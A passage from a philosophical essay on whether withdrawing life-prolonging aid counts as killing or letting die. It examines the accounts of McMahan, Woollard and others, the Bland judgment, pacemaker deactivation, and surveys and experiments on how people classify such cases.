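Persson and Savulescu also offer several counterexamples. In one, Shock, a machine gives a dying patient regular doses of a drug that may prolong his life. His body adapts to the drug so thoroughly that he will die of shock without it. The doctors then discover that the drug isn't prolonging his life, and that in a few minutes he will fall into a coma and die without waking. If they switch the machine off, the shock will kill him at the moment he would have lost consciousness.

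Persson and Savulescu think that switching off the machine kills the patient, because it produces a new cause of death. McMahan can agree, because the doctors made the patient dependent on the drug and so are responsible for the danger of shock. They turn the earlier treatment into a killing when they withdraw the drug. Death from shock is therefore only a weak objection to McMahan's classification.

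Its real target is the idea that killing is harder to justify than letting die. Persson and Savulescu argue that the doctors should switch off the machine if doing so would make things even slightly better for the patient, although it kills him. But the patient loses no conscious life by dying of shock, so the case shows little about killings that deprive the victim of something. Defenders of the distinction can also draw on Frances Kamm's view, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that letting die is often easier to justify because the victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help. She thinks some killings share this feature and can be as easy to justify as letting die.

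In Allergy, the only treatment that might prolong a patient's life carries a small risk of a fatal allergic reaction. He has the reaction, which will kill him unless the doctors quickly stop the treatment, but if they stop it, his disease will kill him just as soon. On McMahan's account, if they stop the treatment they let him die of the disease, and if they continue it they let him die of the reaction, which makes their earlier decision to treat him a killing. So the account implies that they let him die whatever they do. Persson and Savulescu think this is impossible, because you can let something happen only if you could have prevented it.

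This objection seems to depend on an ambiguity. The doctors can prevent a death from the reaction by stopping the treatment, and they can prevent a death from the disease by continuing it. So they could have prevented whichever death they allow. They cannot prevent him from dying at about that time from one cause or the other, but McMahan doesn't have to say that they let that happen.

The aquarium case is more awkward for McMahan's account. If you take a fish out of the sea, you kill it, but the account implies that if you lift a fish out of a tank in which you bred it and have always supplied the water, you let it die. Persson and Savulescu add that if a fish from the sea had slipped into the tank and you emptied the tank of fish, on this account you would kill that fish and let the others die.

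McMahan might avoid this last result. If the sea fish got in without your help, it has been living on your water like the others, so he could say you let it die too. If you caught it and put it there, you took it from a place where it could live without you, so it makes sense to treat that case differently.

McMahan still has to accept that lifting the other fish out of the water merely lets them die, and he defends this tentatively. If you stopped topping up the tank and the water evaporated, most people would say that you let the fish die, and the fish would end up in the same condition as if you had lifted them out. He suggests that we are reluctant to say the same about lifting them out only because it involves doing something to them. He also admits that the case is unclear, because supplying a tank of water may not count as keeping a fish alive. Persson and Savulescu can accept his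 comparison and draw the opposite conclusion, because on their test the difference between lifting the fish out and neglecting the tank is what matters.

Persson and Savulescu's most damaging case may be one they mention only in discussing abortion. You are sheltering from a blizzard and feeding a fire to keep warm. If you stop feeding the fire, you let yourself die of cold. But if you walk out into the snow, you cause your own death, even though you have only left protection you were providing. They chose a case about one's own death because common-sense morality does not treat killing yourself as worse than letting yourself die. Moral judgments about the act are therefore unlikely to distort its classification.

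McMahan could reply that the person who walks out carries the victim away from the protection rather than stopping it, like the rescuer who takes the drowning man back out to sea. This is plausible, but it would also apply to the fish, which leaves the water while the tank stays full. In his book, McMahan developed the account to support the conclusion that a woman who has a fetus removed intact from her womb lets it die, and the reply would threaten that conclusion too. He would have to explain why carrying someone out of a shelter differs from removing a fetus from the body that sustains it.

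### Resisting someone who uses you as a shield

McMahan gives a counterexample to the view that withdrawing protection always causes death. Suppose a gunman is firing at a man, who grabs you and tries to use you as a shield. You struggle free, and the bullets kill him. If doing something that immediately results in a person's death always counted as killing, you would have killed him, which McMahan finds absurd.

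Persson and Savulescu accept most of this. They say that you cause the bullets to kill him, though you don't kill him yourself, and that this isn't absurd as long as causing a death can be permissible. If the other man wins the struggle and the bullets hit you, he has caused your death. They argue that it would be curious if he caused a death by winning but you only allowed one by winning.

The symmetry is doubtful, because the two of you are struggling over your body, not his. Persson and Savulescu's test also implies that if you duck a missile and it hits someone standing behind you, you caused it to hit him, since it would have hit you if you had made no decision and stayed where you were. But *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* mentions ducking a missile as an example of allowing harm by acting.

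This is only a small problem for Persson and Savulescu, since they reject the doctrine of doing and allowing. A defender of the doctrine who adopted their test would need some special justification for ducking. So the shield case is a strong reason for defenders of the doctrine to reject the test, but not for Persson and Savulescu to reject it.

McMahan has doubts about the doctrine himself. The quotation page *doing and allowing* includes a passage from the last page of his 1993 article, where he compares killing one person to save two with letting the two die. He asks whether how someone acts on a single occasion could really matter more than all the good in the additional life that is lost.

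*Two Ways to Kill a Patient* (Bronner 2018) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Bronner argues that "killing" and "causing death" each have two senses, and that a doctor who withdraws treatment does neither in the sense that matters for medical ethics. On this view, Persson and Savulescu could be right that withdrawing treatment causes death in a broad sense, which covers anything that makes a causal difference. The withdrawal might still not cause death in the narrower sense, which covers only doing harm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it remains unclear how to define the narrower sense. We would still need something like McMahan's conditions to say which withdrawals it covers.

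### How far does "resources" reach?

McMahan's broad notion of resources also causes trouble in Gallows. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if the trapdoor belongs to the person who pulls the lever, it may count as a resource that he has to keep supplying. Pulling the lever would then merely allow the hanging. McMahan has a good answer if the same person put the noose around the victim's neck, because that person created the danger and so still counts as killing the victim. But if somebody else put the victim there and the person who pulls the lever only owns the trapdoor, he still seems to kill the victim, although McMahan's conditions seem to imply that he does not.

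The same problem could undermine the Pipe Sealer case. If the worker had kept ownership of the seal, his property would have been protecting the town all along, and taking it back might seem merely to let someone die. McMahan's 1993 article suggests a reply. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* quotes him as saying that a life-support machine draws continuously on the provider's resources and has opportunity costs. Unlike the machine, which uses electricity, the seal just sits on the pipe. But the seal also has an opportunity cost if the worker needs it for another pipe.

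## Does it matter whose resources sustain the aid?

On Fiona Woollard's account, whether the worker in the Pipe Sealer case does or allows harm depends on who owns the seal. If it still belongs to him, he merely allows the chemicals to escape when he takes it back, but if it belongs to the people it protects, he does harm. She draws the same distinction between the two versions of the Violet case in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. A man who takes his own net to save his wife allows a stranger's death, but he does harm if he takes the stranger's net.

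Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, argues that ownership also explains the cases that led McMahan to his conditions. Suppose the client in Impoverished Village has money in an account that pays its interest to the village each month, and the villagers have been buying food with it for over a year. The aid needs no effort from him and has long been working. Woollard holds that he still merely allows harm if he withdraws the money, because it is his. In the original story, he did not set up the aid and counts as its provider only because the money belongs to him. McMahan could answer that aid drawing on the client's money is not self-sustaining in his broad sense, but then McMahan's account would also depend on ownership to decide the case.

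### How a missing barrier becomes part of the harm

Woollard starts from Foot's idea of a harmful sequence. If Bob pushes a boulder downhill and it crushes Victor, the boulder's rolling is part of the sequence that kills him. The lack of a wall in its path is only a background condition. On Woollard's account, an agent does harm if a fact about their behaviour is part of the sequence, and allows harm if their behaviour is relevant only as a background condition.

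Woollard calls a fact "substantial" if it is the kind that can be part of a sequence. Positive facts, which are about what is the case, are substantial. Negative facts, such as the absence of a wall, usually are not. Her 2015 book, *Doing and Allowing Harm*, makes an exception for negative facts that go against what we normally take for granted. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she gave the example of Bob pumping all the oxygen out of her bedroom while she sleeps. The lack of oxygen is then part of the sequence that kills her. In a review of the book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, Blair (2015) explains that the exception also covers Foot's actor. We take it for granted that actors turn up, so the actor's absence is substantial and he does harm by staying away.

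Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot move, and Bob's parked car would stop it. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, so he drives the car to hospital, and the boulder kills Victor. Bob's driving off is a positive fact, but it is relevant to Victor's death only because it leaves nothing in the boulder's path. His departure would have been irrelevant if the boulder had been too big for the car to stop. Woollard holds that anything relevant to a harm solely through a background condition is itself a background condition, so Bob merely allows Victor to die.

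If the car is Victor's, Woollard thinks Bob does harm by driving it away. The car's absence is still a negative fact, but she calls it "relatively substantial", meaning that it can be part of the sequence leading to this particular harm. It is part of the sequence leading to Victor's death because it removes protection that Victor had provided for himself. If plants grow where the car stood, its absence is only a background condition for their growth. In *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, Woollard (2019) adds the moral judgment that she thinks goes with this, which is that Bob may take his own car to save his life but may not take Victor's car.

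As Blair sets it out, the 2015 version of the theory also covers barriers owned by a third party who has legitimately authorised their use to protect the victim, and barriers to which the victim has some claim that does not rest on need. The net in Burning Building is the first kind, which explains why the enemy does harm even though the falling person never owned the net.

Woollard amended her account to handle Schaffer's gun example. The sear belongs to the person who fires, so pulling the trigger seems only to remove the shooter's own barrier. Woollard replies that the sear also keeps the spring under pressure, without which there would be no threat. She therefore counts the absence of an agent's own resource as part of the sequence leading to harm when that resource helped to produce the threat. McMahan's account has trouble with Gallows if the person who pulls the lever owns the trapdoor.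 Woollard's amendment might help there too, since the trapdoor was holding the victim above the drop that killed him.

Blair raises a harder problem, in which Smith stabs Jones in the heart and Jones dies because blood stops reaching his brain. The lack of blood is a negative fact, so Smith seems merely to allow the death. Blair considers the reply that we normally take blood flow for granted, but doubts that it would work where stabbings are common. Woollard can give a better reply, which is that the blood and the heart belong to Jones, so the loss of their protection is relatively substantial for the same reason as the loss of Victor's car.

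Blair's other example is more difficult for Woollard. A woman who is fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car, and a thief steals the car, crashes and dies. Woollard can say that the woman does harm because we take it for granted that cars have brakes. But in a neighbourhood where owners regularly remove their brake cables and thieves know it, Woollard's account seems to imply that the woman merely allows the death. Appealing to ownership doesn't help here, because the woman owns both the car and the cable.

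### Why belonging should matter

Quinn defended the doctrine of doing and allowing by arguing that your body belongs to you only if your say over it can override other people's greater needs. If others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your body would in effect be common property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Howard-Snyder's objection that Quinn has not shown why the protection should be against doing harm in particular, since we could also give people a say by ranking rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half.

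Woollard tries to fill this gap with an idea of Kamm's. One driver swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and another swerves into a tree to save a pedestrian's life. The first avoids imposing on the pedestrian, while the second lets the pedestrian's need impose on him. Woollard distinguishes causal imposition, in which one person's behaviour intrudes on what belongs to another, from normative imposition, in which one person's need gives another a duty to help using what is theirs. She argues that nothing really belongs to you unless you have some protection against both. A car is hardly yours if other people may take it whenever they need it, or if you must let them use it whenever that would do more good.

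The doctrine of doing and allowing provides both protections by making it hard to justify doing harm and easier to justify allowing it. This would explain the Violet cases. When the man takes the stranger's net, he intrudes on something that belongs to the stranger. If he were morally forbidden to take his own net, he would have to leave his property at the stranger's service while his wife died.

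Neither protection is absolute. Woollard thinks you must drive someone who is having a heart attack to hospital, even if the trip seriously damages your car. She also suggests that taking back a net is harder to justify than failing to bring one because a duty to bring it would impose on your body, while a duty to leave it where it is would impose only on your property.

### Need, and what the victim would have had

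Kai Draper would judge the man who pulls away his own net to protect its frame more harshly than Woollard does. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* notes that he describes the agent in a very similar case as "quite clearly a murderer". *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* outlines his alternative to the doctrine. On his view, you unjustly harm someone if they come to harm because you acted, without permission, on something they had a right to. People have rights over their bodies and property, but they can also acquire a right to something by needing it.

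Suppose somebody is sheltering from gunfire behind your car. On Draper's view, you do not unjustly harm him if you drive away to save your own life, because your ownership and your need together outweigh his need, but you do unjustly harm him if you drive away to protect the paintwork, because his need outweighs your ownership. Woollard objects that your reason for moving the car should affect whether you are justified, not whether you do or allow harm. This is a good reason for defenders of the doctrine not to adopt Draper's distinction, because they want to use the classification of conduct as doing or allowing harm to explain how much justification an agent needs. The objection is weaker against Draper himself, who wants to replace the doctrine.

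Ownership plays a different role in Kamm's view. She holds that someone we let die loses only life he would have had with our help, and that the alternative to letting him die is for the agent to suffer interference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both features matter because the victim has a stronger claim to what he has independently of the agent's current efforts. A stranger who falls because you took back your own net loses only what your help would have given him, whereas one who falls because you took his net loses something he had without you. Since Kamm thinks some killings share these features, she can explain the moral difference between the two cases without first deciding whether either is a killing.

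### Removal as a third category

Other philosophers think two categories are too few for these cases. Matthew Hanser adds a third, preventing people from being saved. He considers this a way of doing harm because it deprives the victim of a benefit that was on its way. But he thinks it is in itself no worse than letting someone die, and becomes worse only if the resources that would have saved the victim don't belong to the agent. On this view, the man prevents the stranger from being saved whichever net he takes, and ownership affects only how much justification he needs.

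Hall's *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources* (2008) also treats these cases as a distinct moral category, whether we call them doings or allowings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his three arguments. He says that nobody has shown what denying someone a resource has in common with failing to act. He also says that whether denying a resource is wrong depends largely on who has a right to it, which is not true of ordinary cases of doing and allowing. Finally, he traces the ordinary constraint against doing harm to rights that people have before any political arrangement, whereas a political society can decide how to distribute resources. Woollard could resist the second argument, since on her view hitting someone is also wrong because the victim's body belongs to the victim. The third is harder for her to resist, because nets and cars belong to people in a less basic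 way than bodies do.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call their third category enabling harm. Woollard explains it with their version of Bennett's vehicle story, in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Bill. Sue does harm if she pushes the cart, allows harm if she fails to put a rock in its way, and enables harm if she removes a rock that would have stopped the rolling cart. Removing the rock is an action, but no complete causal process leads from it to Bill's injuries. Such a process can involve releasing energy as well as transferring it, so Sue does harm if she pulls out a rock that is holding the cart still at the top of the hill.

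Barry and Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. They base this ranking on whether someone "gives rise to cost" and how much control that person has over doing so. A review of their book *Responding to Global Poverty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether cost can explain the distinction, because working out the cost already depends on how the agent was causally involved.

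Cases where people withdraw their own aid raise a further difficulty. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019), a reply to critics, Barry says that someone gives rise to cost only if an innocent person would have escaped some deprivation had the first person been absent. Sue meets this condition if the rock was there before she arrived. But if she put the rock there herself, the cart would have hit Bill without her anyway, so she seems not to give rise to cost by taking it away, though she still meets the definition of enabling. To avoid this result, Barry would have to imagine her absent only from the moment she comes back for the rock, and he would need a reason to start there.

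Woollard's main objection is that Barry and Øverland leave out who has a claim to the barrier. She thinks Bob's taking Victor's car belongs with doing harm, although no energy passes from Bob to Victor. The disagreement affects how we classify trade policies. In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, Barry and Øverland conclude that rich countries whose tariffs and farm subsidies worsen poverty abroad enable harm but do not do it. Woollard says of unfavourable trade agreements that removing the barrier is more like doing harm if poor people have a claim to it that does not rest on need, and more like allowing harm if the rich countries have such a claim.

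### Taking back an oxygen machine

Suppose Ben will die within minutes without an oxygen machine. Ada supplied one. It stands in his house, runs on his electricity and needs no attention from her. One day she takes it away, and Ben dies. The accounts give different verdicts depending on the terms on which Ben had the machine.

| How Ben had the machine | Woollard | Draper | Hanser | Barry and Øverland |
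|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada lent it until further notice | Allowing | Depends on Ada's own need | Comparable to letting die | Enabling |
| Ada gave it to him | Doing | Unjust harm | Worse than letting die | Enabling |
| Ada promised it for a year and took it back after six months | Probably doing | Unclear | Unclear | Enabling |
| Ben bought it from Ada | Doing | Unjust harm | Worse than letting die | Enabling |

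The loan is complicated because belonging, in Woollard's sense, does not require legal ownership. A thing belongs to you if you have a privileged say over its current use. A car that Bob has rented or borrowed from a neutral third party therefore counts as his, and a burglar who took the borrowed machine would do harm to Ben. But Ada is the lender, and if she may end the loan whenever she likes, she has kept the final say over the machine's use. If Ben had rented the machine, it would presumably count as his for the period he had paid for.

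The promise gives Ben a claim to the machine for the rest of the year, and that claim does not depend on how badly he needs it. The claim therefore seems to meet the condition in Woollard's 2015 theory. If so, Ada does harm by taking the machine in June but would merely allow harm by taking it after the year ended. Hanser's test does not settle the matter, because Ada owns the machine throughout. On Draper's view, the promise might give Ben a further right, but we cannot tell from ownership and need alone how much weight that right would have.

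Kamm's test separates the loan from the purchase, but how it applies to the gift is less clear. Ben would not have had the machine without Ada, yet her help ended when she gave it to him, so he seems to have it independently of her current efforts. Hall would call all four cases denials of a resource and ask who had the right to it. If a society can decide how to distribute its resources, that right may depend partly on its laws about loans and medical equipment.

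Woollard's and McMahan's accounts agree about all five ways of stopping in the cellar example. They could differ if the AI agent had installed the floodgate and still owned it. Opening the gate would then count as merely allowing the flood on Woollard's account, but might count as doing harm on McMahan's, because the gate needed nothing further from the agent.

It is also doubtful that an AI agent owns anything. Suppose the powered pump and its electricity belong to the agent's operator, who has authorised their use to protect the householder. Then the agent would do harm by switching off the pump, although it would merely allow harm if the pump were its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard later argued that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not yet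 exist.

### Does the theory presuppose property?

Woollard faces a version of the circularity charge that Persson and Savulescu brought against McMahan, because ownership is itself a moral notion. The distinction between doing and allowing is meant to help explain what people may do to one another, but she seems to assume much of the answer when she says that the net belongs to the stranger.

Woollard replies that we do classify cases by who owns the resources. In McMahan's Theft case, a man who needs an expensive operation to avoid disfigurement seizes a wealthy person's wallet. The owner chases him and takes it back, and the man becomes disfigured. Although the owner acted, he only allowed the harm. If the wallet had belonged to the sick man, taking it would have counted as doing harm. Woollard thinks there are too many such cases to dismiss as distortions. She adds that if doing harm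 means intruding on someone, the distinction between doing and allowing harm should depend on what belongs to that person.

This reply explains why ownership belongs in the classification but leaves a second worry, from Bennett. Woollard says that nothing belongs to us without protection against both kinds of imposition, but we could instead say that our bodies "belong*" to us, in a sense that protects us equally against others' doing harm and their allowing it. She answers that such a right would give each of us a claim on other people's bodies. We would all have to use our bodies to keep others from harm, so none of us would be free to use our own.

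This answer is most secure when someone withdraws the use of their own body, as Thomson's woman does from the violinist, and less secure when they take back a machine. Woollard acknowledges that she defends the doctrine only on a condition, which is that some version of it holds if anything genuinely belongs to us. She does not say what belongs to whom, and counts it as an advantage that people with different views about property can accept her argument. But those people will disagree about whether particular withdrawals do harm. She also told Marshall that many actual claims to resources are questionable, because the present division results from a long history of oppression and exploitation.

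### Can relying on a loan create a claim?

A borrower may organise his life around what he has borrowed. Woollard considers this in a note on the villagers who have lived for a year on the interest from the client's account. She says the client may owe them appropriate notice before stopping the payments, but that he still merely allows harm if he stops them. On this view, the villagers' reliance may give the client an additional duty, but it doesn't change whose money it is.

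This is plausible if the villagers are no worse off than if he had never helped. But suppose Ben sold his own oxygen machine when Ada lent him hers, and she knew it. By taking hers back without warning, she leaves him without protection he would have had if she had never helped. McMahan could say that she allows Ben to die but turns the earlier loan into an act that killed him. Woollard could keep her classification and say that Ada's duty to give notice is unusually strong.

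However, that duty may give Ben a claim to the machine. A warning is no use to him if Ada takes the machine at the same time, so he must be entitled to keep it while he finds another. This entitlement comes from what he gave up in reliance on the loan, and someone who needed the machine just as badly but had never borrowed it would have no such entitlement. Ben's claim therefore seems not to rest on need alone, which is enough on Woollard's 2015 account to make the machine's absence part of the harmful sequence. If so, Ada does harm by taking the machine today, but would merely allow harm by taking it after giving Ben enough time to replace it.

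## How do courts, clinicians and survey respondents classify withdrawal?

Doctors regularly withdraw life support from patients who will die without it, so courts have had to decide whether this counts as killing. The leading English decision is the House of Lords' *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993).

Anthony Bland was 17 when a crush at the Hillsborough football ground in 1989 damaged his lungs and cut off the oxygen to his brain. Afterwards he could breathe and his eyes opened, but he was aware of nothing and had no prospect of recovery. Nurses fed him through a tube from his nose to his stomach. His doctor and his family wanted to stop the feeding, which would lead to his death within two weeks. A coroner warned the doctor that he risked criminal proceedings, so the hospital trust asked the courts to declare in advance that stopping would be lawful. The Official Solicitor, who represented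 Bland, argued that stopping would be murder. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled for the trust.

English law generally punishes someone for failing to prevent a death only if that person had a duty to prevent it. Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted that the purpose of stopping the feeding was to bring about Bland's death. The case therefore depended on whether stopping was an act or an omission and, if an omission, whether the doctors had a duty to continue feeding him.

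Lord Goff held that discontinuing life support is an omission, just as never starting it is, because in both cases the doctor declines to take a step that might keep the patient from dying of an existing condition. Lord Browne-Wilkinson conceded that removing the feeding tube is physically a positive act, but thought that the law would be drawing "intolerably fine distinctions" if it classified the removal that way. The staff could get the same result by leaving the tube in place and supplying no more food. Similarly, a hospital could fit a ventilator with a clock that somebody has to reset every 12 hours, and then not reset it. This device is almost the same as Foot's respirator, which a doctor must turn on each morning.

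Classifying the withdrawal as an omission was not enough to make it lawful. Lord Mustill compared the case with one from 1918, in which starving a helpless person had counted as murder, and asked how the essential facts differed. The Lords distinguished the two cases by the limits of the doctors' duty. Doctors may treat a patient who cannot consent only while the treatment is in his best interests. Once feeding no longer benefited Bland, the doctors had no right to continue the invasive feeding, and so no duty to do so.

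### The intruder at the same machine

Lord Goff also considered an intruder who maliciously switches off a life-support machine. The intruder may make exactly the same movements as the doctor, but Lord Goff held that he interferes with treatment the doctor is providing, and that this cannot be called an omission. McMahan's first condition, published the same year, distinguishes the intruder from the doctor for the same reason. Lord Goff's argument does not depend on the intruder's malice.

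The argument about the clock depends on the fact that the doctor was the one providing the treatment. An intruder who walks past the clock without resetting it also merely omits to act. If switching off a ventilator were equivalent to not resetting its clock, an intruder who switched it off would only be omitting to keep the patient alive. So the comparison with the clock alone cannot show that the doctor's act is an omission.

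Persson and Savulescu object to the decision in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*. They agree that the staff would let Bland die if they did not replace an empty food bag. But pulling out the tube changes his condition from having a tube to having none, and they say this change leads to his death. They think the court should have recognised that removing the tube causes death, and then explained how it differs from euthanasia.

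This objection is weak on the facts of the case. Lord Browne-Wilkinson had pointed out that the tube does nothing without food, so removing it does not in itself cause the death. Persson and Savulescu's own test also seems to imply that stopping the feeding lets Bland die, since he would have starved if the staff had made no decision and brought no food. The objection has more force against switching off a ventilator that would otherwise have kept running, because tube feeding continues only if someone brings more food. The Lords nevertheless treated the two alike.

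The judges in *Bland* had little confidence in the distinction they were applying. Lord Mustill called it "morally and intellectually dubious", but said that the judges had to take the law as they found it. Lord Browne-Wilkinson found it difficult to give a moral reason why doctors may let a patient die slowly from lack of food but may not give him a quick lethal injection. Lord Goff said that the difference ultimately depends on what a doctor's duty can include, and that the law excludes lethal injections from that duty for reasons of policy. The case is therefore good evidence of how English law classifies withdrawals, but it gives little support to the view that withdrawing treatment is an omission in any deeper sense.

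The law differs in other countries. Israel's Dying Patient Act 2005, for example, limits the withdrawal of ventilation. Gilbar and Karako-Eyal (2018) interviewed Israeli physicians and found that their practice differs from the law.

### Is stopping treatment the same as never starting it?

Lord Goff's comparison resembles a standard claim in medical ethics, that withholding treatment and withdrawing it are morally equivalent. The basic argument is that if a treatment is not worth giving, it makes no difference whether somebody has already started it. A second, practical argument is that if doctors could not stop a treatment once they had begun, they would have a reason not to try treatments that might work.

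A doctor who sees no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment may think that both allow death, or that withdrawing causes death but is no worse for that. *The withholding/withdrawing distinction in the end-of-life debate* considers the argument that a physician who interrupts treatment directly causes the patient's death, while one who withholds treatment does not causally contribute to it. The paper cites Rachels's story of Smith and Jones for the reply that this causal difference need not matter morally.

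Surveys of clinicians give very different results. In *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment* (2026), which concerned critically ill children, 89% of respondents agreed that there is no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment. Only 73% rejected the statement that withdrawing is more ethical, so some respondents must have accepted the equivalence without rejecting a claim that contradicts it. In an older Korean study, *Survey of controversial issues of end-of-life treatment decisions in Korea*, only 23.9% of 503 healthcare workers equated the two, about the same as the 25.0% of 997 people outside healthcare.

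A Thai study, *Physicians' experiences and perceptions about withholding and withdrawal life-sustaining treatment* (2024), suggests that some doctors resist equating withdrawing treatment with withholding it because withdrawing feels more like taking action, which can make it emotionally harder. But this feeling doesn't always affect how doctors classify withdrawal. In interviews for *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia* (2024), many participants counted both withholding and withdrawing as letting someone die, and contrasted them with killing.

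The patient's wishes may matter more to the public than whether treatment has begun. *Attitudes about withholding or withdrawing life-prolonging treatment, euthanasia, assisted suicide* (2022) reports a Croatian survey of about 1,200 people. For dying patients who were suffering unbearably and wished to die, 38.1% of respondents agreed with not starting treatment and 37.8% with withdrawing it. Agreement fell to 19.7% and 14.4% when the survey statements did not mention the patients' wishes.

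Survey respondents do not always think that withdrawing treatment is worse than withholding it, either. *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding* (2025) compared the two in eleven circumstances where a health system might ration treatment. Respondents considered withholding more problematic in four and withdrawing more problematic in two. They may sometimes object more to withholding because starting a treatment at least lets doctors find out whether it works.

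### Switching off a pacemaker

A pacemaker sits inside the patient's body and can run for years on its own battery. *Overcoming Conflicting Definitions of "Euthanasia," and of "Assisted Suicide"* classifies switching one off as withdrawing treatment if the device works continuously, and as withholding treatment if it only stands by in case the heart needs it.

The rule for devices on stand-by resembles McMahan's condition about aid that is not yet operative. But he applies that condition only to the person who provided the aid, and with good reason. If an enemy secretly disabled a stand-by pacemaker and the patient later died, it would be strange to say that the enemy had only withheld treatment.

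The reasoning in *Bland* helps little with a pacemaker that works continuously. The device works without the doctor, so she is not ceasing to do something when she switches it off. A pacemaker also differs from an empty feeding tube because it keeps the heart beating itself. On McMahan's account, it resembles the seal on the factory pipe because the aid is operative and nearly self-sustaining. The doctor who switches it off therefore seems to kill the patient, even if she implanted the device herself. McMahan could reply that a pacemaker needs check-ups and eventually a new battery, but the seal might also need an occasional inspection. If the doctor instead waits for the battery to run down and does not replace it, she allows the death on almost any account.

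Woollard's account depends on who owns the pacemaker, which is presumably the patient. A doctor who disables it against the patient's will therefore does harm. If he asks her to switch it off, she has the owner's permission, which seems to make a large moral difference. Lord Goff held that a competent patient may require doctors to discontinue life support, and that a doctor who complies is not assisting a suicide. However, the patient's request cannot by itself make deactivation a case of allowing harm, because a doctor who gives a lethal injection at the patient's request still kills him. Someone who thinks deactivation is permissible can call it a justified killing, or can give up McMahan's view that withdrawing self-sustaining aid is killing.

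### Do people classify by what they condemn?

*Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) reported two experiments in which people were more likely to see behaviour as doing, rather than allowing, if it was morally bad. Persson and Savulescu suspected that McMahan's moral views also affected how he classified conduct.

In one scenario from *What counts as killing and what as letting die?*, a homeless patient dies as a result of a doctor's behaviour. Half the participants read that the doctor was concerned for the patient's dignity. The others read that the doctor behaved in the same way but looked down on the patient and wanted to save time and hospital resources. Participants who condemned euthanasia were more likely to say that the doctor ended the patient's life. This result is only a correlation, since the researchers could vary the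 doctor's motive but not the participants' views on euthanasia.

*How do people use 'killing', 'letting die' and related bioethical concepts?* (Rodríguez-Arias et al., 2020) extended this work to other end-of-life decisions. The participants were 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople studying other subjects. Each read three scenarios, in which a doctor did not put a patient on a ventilator, took a patient off one, or injected a lethal substance. Half the participants read that the patients had consented, and the other half read that they had objected. Participants then said whether the doctor ended the patient's life or allowed it to end, and whether the doctor or the illness caused the death. They also chose whether to say that the doctor killed the patient, let the patient die, or enabled the death.

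Consent affected the answers in all three scenarios. According to the discussion section, as quoted by Ethical Psychology, participants tended to say that a doctor who followed the patient's wishes allowed the life to end, and that the illness caused the death. If the doctor disregarded those wishes, they tended to say the doctor ended the life and caused the death. Some even described not starting a ventilator as killing when the patient had wanted it. In an essay on the study, Hannikainen, Monasterio-Astobiza and Rodríguez-Arias call the view that fits this pattern "deontic". On this view, "killing" refers to deaths that result from a breach of medical duty.

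Woollard could explain these results differently. Consent changes what people think of the doctor, but it also determines whether the doctor has the patient's permission to remove a barrier. On her account, that could affect whether the doctor does harm, so participants might have been responding to a real difference between the cases. She could also explain why not starting a ventilator can look like killing, since we take it for granted that doctors will give patients treatment they want and need, as we assume actors will turn up. The homeless patient is harder for her to explain, because a doctor's contempt doesn't give the patient any new claim.

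Other experiments suggest that moral judgment is only part of the explanation. Cushman and Young (2011) found an influence in the opposite direction. Whether someone acted or did not act affected moral judgments mainly by changing what people thought had caused the harm. Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, found that an agent's intentions affected whether people thought an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects determined whether they called it a killing. If people called acts killings simply because they thought them wrong, the agent's intentions should have affected both answers.

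### Do people recognise a third category?

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether people treat removing a barrier as a separate category. They ran three experiments, each with 240 American participants recruited online. Each participant read one of eight short stories based on the rolling cart, with John in place of Sue and Tom in place of Bill, so each story had 30 readers per experiment. In the culpable versions, John knows that Tom is in danger and could easily avoid the injury. In the innocent versions, he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to.

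In the first experiment, participants could choose only between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second experiment added "enabling harm". In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| What John does | Doing, when there were two options | Doing / allowing / enabling, when there were three | Should compensate (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
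| Pushes the cart, culpable | 83% | 80% / 7% / 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushes the cart, innocent | 57% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 4.87 |
| Places no rock, culpable | 10% | 3% / 77% / 20% | 4.27 |
| Places no rock, innocent | 7% | 3% / 80% / 17% | 2.63 |
| Removes the rock, culpable | 63% | 33% / 30% / 37% | 5.87 |
| Removes the rock, innocent | 20% | 13% / 23% / 63% | 2.50 |

The results were similar in the remaining pair of stories, in which John puts down a rock that keeps Tom from getting out of the way.

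These results are good evidence that people find it hard to classify removing a barrier as either doing or allowing harm, but weaker evidence for Barry and Øverland's third category, enabling. When John knowingly removed the rock, "enabling" got only one more vote than "doing". When he innocently pushed the cart, more than half the participants chose "enabling", although on Barry and Øverland's theory pushing it is clearly doing harm. Many participants may have used "enabling" as a milder word for contributing to an accident.

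The compensation ratings for removing the rock were close to those for pushing the cart when John was culpable, and to those for placing no rock when he was innocent. Barry and colleagues take this to show that people treat enabling as morally distinct. But John's culpability depends largely on what he knows, and they concede that this knowledge, rather than moral disapproval, might explain why his culpability affected how people classified the cases.

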